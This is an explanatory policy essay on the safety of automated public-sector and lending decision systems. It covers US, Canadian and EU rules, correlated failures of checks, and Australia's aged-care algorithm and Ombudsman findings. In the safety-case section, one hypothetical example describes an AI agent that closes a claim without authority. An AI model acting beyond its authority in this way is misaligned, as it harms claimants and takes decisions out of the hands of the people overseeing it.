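### High-impact AI in American agencies

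*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), covers federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, and no later memorandum appears to have replaced it. It applies to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. A system can be "high-impact" even if a person makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*, OMB presumes that AI that allocates care under public insurance is high-impact.

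Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for such systems:

1. Test the system before use, in a way that reflects expected conditions.
2. Complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate the system.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
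6. Offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, to the extent the law allows.

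Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the required practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply those practices where practicable. The memorandum gives no figure for "limited". In a programme like Medicare's six-state pilot of prior authorisation, even a small error rate could affect many patients.

OMB also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If the hypothetical home-care agency were federal, the seven practices might not apply to its rule about adult relatives. If it used machine learning instead, the agency could follow all seven and still wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year, because the practices don't set an acceptable error rate. The claimants couldn't sue under the memorandum either, because it creates no rights for the public.

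### Canada's impact levels

Canada's directive requires a federal department to complete a questionnaire before it launches a system. The weighted questions cover the system's design, data and effects. The score places the system on one of four levels, from level I, for brief and reversible effects, to level IV, for irreversible and perpetual ones. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that applying the safeguards required at a system's level does not lower that level.

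Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, every department must test its data and model for unintended bias before launch. It must then monitor outcomes on a regular schedule, publish information on how well the system works and tell people how to challenge decisions. From level II upwards, experts must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

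Departments that buy proprietary software must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. Otherwise, they might need the supplier's consent to investigate a suspicious refusal.

The Treasury Board can impose consequences under the Financial Administration Act on departments that do not comply with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Consistent decisions are one of the directive's aims, but it does not require departments to test whether a case gets the same decision twice. It also sets no limit on wrongful refusals. The Government of Canada drafted further amendments in November 2024, according to its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), so some details may have changed.

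### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers all three sectors. Its high-risk category includes stand-alone systems that assess people's credit or eligibility for essential public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 place the following duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system:

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
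| 9 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand |
| 10 | Use relevant data that represent the people and conditions the system is meant for |
| 11 | Prepare technical documentation showing that the system complies |
| 12 | Build the system to record events automatically |
| 13 | Tell the organisation using the system how accurate it is and when it may cause harm |
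| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and can guard against automation bias |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently" in those respects throughout their lives. The word "appropriate" leaves a good deal open, and under Article 9 the provider chooses the thresholds, which must suit the system's intended purpose. A system could arguably meet the consistency requirement by keeping its error rate at 2 per cent, even if it gave the same claimant different answers on different days. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs.

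The provider's duties continue after sale. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents. Both can report only the harms they learn about.

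The main duties under the EU AI Act do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, attributes part of the difficulty in applying them to late technical standards. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that many of these standards are now expected towards the end of 2026. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review reports that this is a 16-month delay for credit assessment.

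According to Cuatrecasas, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The monitoring and incident duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they should in practice start on the same dates because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

The same amendment allows organisations that develop or use high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A benefits agency could use such data to check whether its software wrongly refuses disabled people more often than others.

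### The four properties compared

In the table, "binding" means that an organisation within the rule's scope has a legal or administrative duty, although the duty may be vague. The FDA column covers only software that counts as a device.

| Property | SR 26-2 | FDA device rules | M-25-21 | Canadian directive | EU AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Guidance: check that the model performs as expected | No separate test; may form part of the evidence for approval | Absent as a separate requirement | An aim, but with no test | Binding: stable accuracy and robustness, though not necessarily identical decisions |
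| Harm avoidance | Guidance on financial risk; harm to applicants absent | Binding: review before sale for many devices | Binding: impact assessment and human oversight | Binding: impact assessment, with stricter safeguards at higher levels | Binding: identify and reduce risks |
| Rare-condition reliability | Guidance: outlier analysis and monitoring for changed conditions | No separate test; depends on the evidence the FDA requires | Binding: monitor for unforeseen circumstances, where feasible | Rare cases absent; monitoring of outcomes binding | Binding: representative data and robustness |
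| Feedback | Guidance for users; affected people absent | Binding: reports of deaths and serious injuries; appeals absent | Binding: appeals and public feedback, when appropriate | Binding: outcome monitoring and information about recourse | Binding: monitoring and incident reports, with a right to an explanation of some decisions |

None of these rules sets a general maximum rate of wrongful decisions. They mostly require mechanisms such as assessments and human oversight, and leave organisations to decide how much harm is acceptable. They address consistency less than the other safety requirements.

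The scope of the rules can matter more than anything in the table. SR 26-2, M-25-21 and the AI Act all exclude software that only applies rules written by people. This is partly reasonable because officials can read such rules and ordinary administrative law already applies to them. But Robodebt and Australia's aged-care tool are both rule-based, and Robodebt's rule harmed hundreds of thousands of people even though it was readable. The Canadian approach covers this kind of failure because it depends on what the software does rather than how it works.

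### Flexible guidance or enforceable thresholds

Supporters of flexible guidance argue that a single standard cannot suit every organisation. A credit model that covers millions of borrowers deserves more scrutiny than a model that forecasts demand for bank cards. Orrick reports that supervisors had applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks. Fixed rules can also become outdated. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the regulators excluded generative AI because it changes too quickly for a fixed framework, and that banks still need to govern it. European lawmakers set duties before the standards were ready and then had to postpone those duties, which supports part of this argument.

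Thresholds are also hard to enforce for small groups. Suppose a regulator fined the home-care agency whenever it wrongly refused more than 2 per cent of eligible people with motor neurone disease in a year. There are about 50 such people, so two wrongful refusals would be too many. If each had a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful refusal, the probability of a fine would be

$$1-0.98^{50}-50(0.02)(0.98)^{49}\approx 26\%$$

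The regulator would fine the agency in about one year in four even though the agency's true error rate met the standard. If the true rate were 6 per cent, the agency would still avoid a fine in about one year in five. The regulator could pool several years of data, but would then take longer to discover a fault.

On the other hand, flexible guidance gives the most discretion to the organisation that saves money by doing less. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises SR 26-2 for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems of AI themselves. Supervisors may also find it hard to intervene early if they first have to show that a bank's practices are unsafe. A claimant has even less power, because she cannot enforce guidance or an error limit that nobody has set.

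Regulators can require an organisation to set a limit without choosing the number, as in the trading rule that Knight Capital broke. A similar rule for benefits would require each agency to publish its own limit on wrongful refusals, have independent experts audit a random sample, and stop automated refusals if the evidence showed it had exceeded the limit. An agency could still choose a lax limit, but it would have to defend that number in public before anyone lost their care.

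## Whether the separate properties add up to a safe system

The home-care agency could publish a limit for each of the four properties, pass every test, and still run an unsafe system. Anyone who divides safety into separate requirements assumes that a system that meets them all is safe as a whole. That assumption can be false because a measure that improves one property may weaken another, several safeguards may fail for the same reason, or a task may go undone because two people each believe the other is doing it.

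*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example from equipment maintenance. A program retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, yet when engineers examine each part of the system separately, none appears to have failed.

### Safeguards that get in each other's way

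The best-known conflict is between consistency and harm avoidance. Suppose the agency lets caseworkers change the software's result. Its consistency requirement allows no more than 10 of 1,000 claimants to get a different decision when a second caseworker reassesses them. If each caseworker changes 3 per cent of results, and any two of them choose their cases independently, they will disagree on

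$$2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 \approx 5.8\%$$

of claimants. Only about 942 would get the same decision, and the agency would fail its own test.

An agency could pass the test again by banning overrides, but it would lose a check on wrongful refusals. The test penalises disagreement among staff rather than overrides as such, and two caseworkers who changed the same 3 per cent of results would never disagree. Training and written criteria can reduce disagreement, so the conflict is milder than it looks.

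Safeguards can also need the same staff. Suppose the agency's clinicians have 400 hours a week for checking decisions. Reviewing refusals of people who cannot eat without help takes 200 hours, deciding the claims on which the software abstains takes 150, and appeals take another 150. Each safeguard would pass a trial on its own, but together they need 500 hours a week. After a year the clinicians would be 5,200 hours behind, or 13 weeks' work, and they would probably start to read the files faster. The agency would only discover this by running all three safeguards at once.

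Feedback can also make decisions inconsistent. If an appeal exposes a faulty rule and the agency corrects it, the agency may approve a claimant in April after refusing an identical one in March. It should resolve this inconsistency by rechecking the March refusals rather than by keeping the faulty rule.

### Three checks that miss the same people

Agencies often defend a risky system by pointing to the number of checks around it. Suppose a refusal letter goes out only after a caseworker, a clinician and a quality team have each looked at the claim, and each misses 10 per cent of wrongful refusals. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

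$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1 per cent. Of 1,000 wrongful refusals, one would get through.

But all three work from the same interview record. If the form has no question about a relative's health, nobody who relies on it can see that the husband listed as a carer is too frail to help. Suppose that a missing fact of this kind defeats all three checks in 5 per cent of cases. Each check still misses 10 per cent overall, so in the remaining 95 per cent of cases it must miss a share $q$ such that

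$$0.05 + 0.95\,q = 0.10, \quad\text{which gives}\quad q \approx 0.053$$

The share that all three miss is then

$$0.05 + 0.95\,q^3 \approx 0.0501$$

or about 5 per cent. About 50 of the 1,000 people lose their care instead of one, and nobody could have predicted this from the three checks' separate scores, which are the same in both cases.

The arithmetic also affects what the agency should buy next.

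| Checks on 1,000 wrongful refusals | People whom every check misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, each missing 10% | 1 |
| Three checks that share a cause of failure in 5% of cases | 50 |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 50 |
| The same three, plus an independent check that misses half | 25 |

A fourth expert reading the same file would catch almost no additional mistakes. A telephone call to the claimant's home would catch far more, even if it missed half of them, because the caller could learn something that is not in the record.

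Pan and colleagues warn engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that the components fail independently. They cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they point out that a later stage that adds no new information only reprocesses what the earlier stages had. An agency that used one language model to check another's refusals would need to know whether both had been given the same incomplete summary.

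The agency could find out with fairly little work whether the checks fail together. It could take 100 refusals that it knows to be wrong and send each one through all three checks. If the checks are independent, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 100 would get past all three. If they have the shared weakness, about five would, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 per cent. The cases have to be real, because cases invented by staff will leave out the problems that nobody on the staff has thought of.

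Shared causes can also make a trend look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions when driverless cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, perhaps because one cause can produce several events. When the researchers allowed for this extra variation, the margin of error grew by more than 40 per cent and they could no longer distinguish Waymo's improvement from no change. Counts of complaints about a benefits system need the same correction if the complaints arrive in bunches.

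The problem can also arise across organisations. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, about one person is refused by all three. If the lenders all buy the same credit score and follow it, all three refuse the same 100 people. Each lender's error rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the lenders one at a time would miss the difference.

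In an October 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economists Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat study lenders whose screening errors overlap. Their paper is theoretical, so it does not measure how many borrowers are refused by every lender in practice. To find out, a regulator would have to follow applicants from lender to lender. Even then, nobody would learn whether the people refused everywhere would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem.

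### A change in the law that nobody programmed

The third kind of failure can occur without a mistake in the software. In Australia, people who receive unemployment benefits must complete certain activities, and a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework can stop the payments of those who do not. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the system continued to cancel payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines why the employment department never incorporated the new law into its policies and processes.

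According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the unlawful cancellations happened partly because people wrongly assumed that the officials who drafted the law knew how the automated system worked. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers advising on a different matter raised it. The department then took almost 10 months to decide to pause the cancellations.

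Tests of the four properties could easily have missed this, because the software was consistent and did what its programmers had written. Analysts drawing an STPA control diagram would have been more likely to find it, since they would have had to draw an arrow from the people who drafted the law to the people who maintained the code, and put a name at each end.

### How Australia's aged-care tool took shape

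Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool has all three problems. One algorithm uses the assessor's record of the interview to set the older person's funding level, and another uses it to set their priority, which affects how long they wait for home care. According to SocialMag, the assessor still helps prepare a support plan and approves some services, but only within the limits set by the software's result.

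The rules behind the funding levels are based on experts' estimates of how much support a person would need, given a set of answers. The Hindustan Times article calls this method second best. The better method is to assess many people, see what care they turn out to need, and then check whether that care produces good results. The article adds that the algorithm may systematically allocate less funding than experts would.

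The government had reason to change the earlier arrangements. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments*, results varied, and people whose needs changed often had to switch to a different assessment organisation. The department has also argued that funding is limited and that a standard method allocates it more equitably.

A Senate inquiry heard that officials decided before the 2024–25 federal budget to remove the assessors' power of override, and that the change took effect on 1 November 2025 (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). The change seems to have surprised many of those affected. Assessors had expected to apply their clinical judgement to the results, HelloCare (2026) reports, and Lynda Henderson, a member of the group that helped design the tool, called the outcome a betrayal of the group's intentions. Emails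 in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show officials circulating "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, 18 days before the change took effect.

There were 989 requests for review in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to Senate hearing figures cited in David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page that supports the opposition's campaign against the tool. That is about 14 times as many a month, though the figures do not show how much the number of assessments also changed.

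Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 reviews:

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. As with Medicare appeals, this rate is weak evidence about people who never asked for a review. The other 317 of the 541 requests, nearly three in five, ended without any ruling on whether the decision was right.

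### The Ombudsman's findings and the government's reply

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found in a report published on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", although consistency is the tool's main justification. According to Orange City Life, he also doubted whether the department understood the legal framework it had created.

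Some of his findings concern gaps between organisations. The department pays outside organisations to carry out the assessments, under five-year contracts worth 1.5 billion Australian dollars, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The department had not made sure that these organisations met the contracts' quality-control requirements, nor checked that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. The algorithm depends on the assessors' answers. If an assessor records them badly, the assessor cannot correct the result, and the department's staff never meet the claimant.

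Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report appeared, but he said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

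EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical validity or establish how often people received a wrong result. In April, MND Australia had asked, on behalf of people with motor neurone disease, for an inquiry into the algorithm itself as well as the complaints (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence that the department ran the system badly, but it does not show how many of the funding levels are wrong.

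The override that Anderson recommended would apply when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation route for complex cases. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, had said in July that assessment organisations, rather than families, would start an escalation, in "a very small number of cases" where the tool does not capture a complex set of conditions (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

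Parliament has pushed for further changes. Opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to restore the override. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a Senate committee has also published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. Senators argued that the tools often underestimate what people need.

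### The tool judged on the four properties

The strongest argument for the tool is its consistency. Its rules-based algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may record the same person differently, so consistent decisions also depend on how often assessors agree. As evidence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, but these figures count assessments and don't measure agreement between assessors.

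The system does badly on harm avoidance, because no qualified person can stop a clinically inappropriate result before it takes effect. One family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months. A single complaint cannot establish an error rate. Some people also have to wait, since more than 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June. But delay does much more harm to a person whose illness is getting worse, and an assessor who recognised this had no power to act on it.

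The same complaint applies to rare conditions. The algorithm produces a result for every combination of answers and cannot abstain. In explaining the escalation route, Rae concedes that some complex conditions do not fit the tool. The route will help only if assessors recognise those cases and someone decides them quickly enough.

People can ask for a review, and reviewers do change decisions, but this feedback has worked poorly. For most of the first year, applicants had no adequate public explanation of how their answers produced a result, so they could not easily tell what to dispute. The Ombudsman also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults, so a successful complaint may have helped only the person who made it.

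On this evidence, the tool partly meets the requirement for consistency and has not been shown to meet the other three. The properties also interact. The government gave up a safeguard against harm to gain consistency. Both algorithms also use the answers from one interview, so a single missing fact could lower a person's funding and lengthen their wait.

Restoring the override would correct only some of these mistakes. An assessor who thinks the rules give too little weight to dementia could raise the funding level, but one who missed the dementia during the interview would see nothing wrong with the result, because the override relies on the same assessor's observations. Overrides might also bring back some of the old inconsistency, and assessors who sympathise with the person they are assessing may raise funding more often than they lower it. The department could watch for both problems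 by auditing a random sample of overrides, but it would first have to check the assessors' qualifications.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers in several industries bring separate test results together in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can check. A safety case differs from a list of requirements because engineers must also argue that the smaller claims together are enough to support the claim about the whole system.

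In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues (2025) say this argument should be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety alongside matters such as privacy and equity, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. An integrated argument connects the technical evidence to the social and ethical evidence, so that a reader can trace each claim. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, which includes considering the setting and matching effort to risk. A balanced argument for the aged-care tool would have required the department to record what older people lost when it removed the override.

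Pan and colleagues are more specific about the evidence, holding that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence collected under those conditions. They look for failures at four levels. In the home-care agency, the failures might be software that misreads a form, a process that skips the clinician's check, an AI agent that closes a claim without authority, and an appeals office that never tells the policy team what it learns. They also add two dimensions to the four that Rabanser and colleagues measure. *Recoverability* covers how quickly people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and *governability* covers whether they can audit and constrain the system over time.

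Their most useful rule for public agencies is that evidence expires. It supports a claim only while the system and its conditions stay materially the same, so a change to the model, the data it consults or the software around it should trigger new tests of whatever the change affects. The case should list these triggers in advance. Part of the home-care agency's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | The evidence expires when |
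|---|---|---|
| The agency wrongly refuses no more than 2% of eligible claimants | Independent audit of a random sample | The scoring rules or the mix of claimants changes |
| The three checks seldom miss the same person | 100 known wrongful refusals sent through all three | The interview form changes, or two checks start to use the same summary |
| Clinicians can review every claim that reaches them | Hours logged with all the safeguards running | Staff leave, or the software abstains more often |
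| Somebody tells the programmers about each change in the law | Named officials, and dated records of the last change | Either official changes jobs |

Only the first claim is about a property of the decisions. The other three are about conflicts, shared causes and gaps. An agency that tested its four properties one by one would have had no reason to write down those three claims.

Under the rule about expiry, much of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's evidence for its tool no longer counts. The department's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial* ran between April and July 2023. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department's trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They could show that assessors could use the questions, but not that the funding levels were right after the rules, the law and the assessors' powers had changed.

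If all the evidence expired with every small correction, the agency could never finish testing, or would put off repairs to keep its certificate. Pan and colleagues ask for new tests only of the affected parts, which is sensible but depends on someone knowing which parts those are. Their worked examples involve driverless cars, a classifier in a laboratory and a simulation of errors in machine perception, so they do not prove that the method works for benefits.

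Critics, including Leveson, object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and stop when they have enough. A long document backed by thousands of assessments can also impress a minister who has no time to ask what the assessments tested.

Defenders reply that officials who favour a system will be biased with or without a safety case, and that a written argument at least gives an opponent specific claims to challenge. An agency could therefore pay an independent team to build the strongest case that the system is unsafe, give the team the same records, and require whoever wrote the safety case to answer each point before launch. This reply is persuasive only if the team can delay the launch, since otherwise the agency can respond to its objections in writing and proceed unchanged.

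In the Australian case, asking which version of the tool the 22,000 trials had tested would have been enough to expose their weakness. The Ombudsman answered that question almost a year after assessors lost their override. A reviewer with the power to delay that change could have asked it beforehand.
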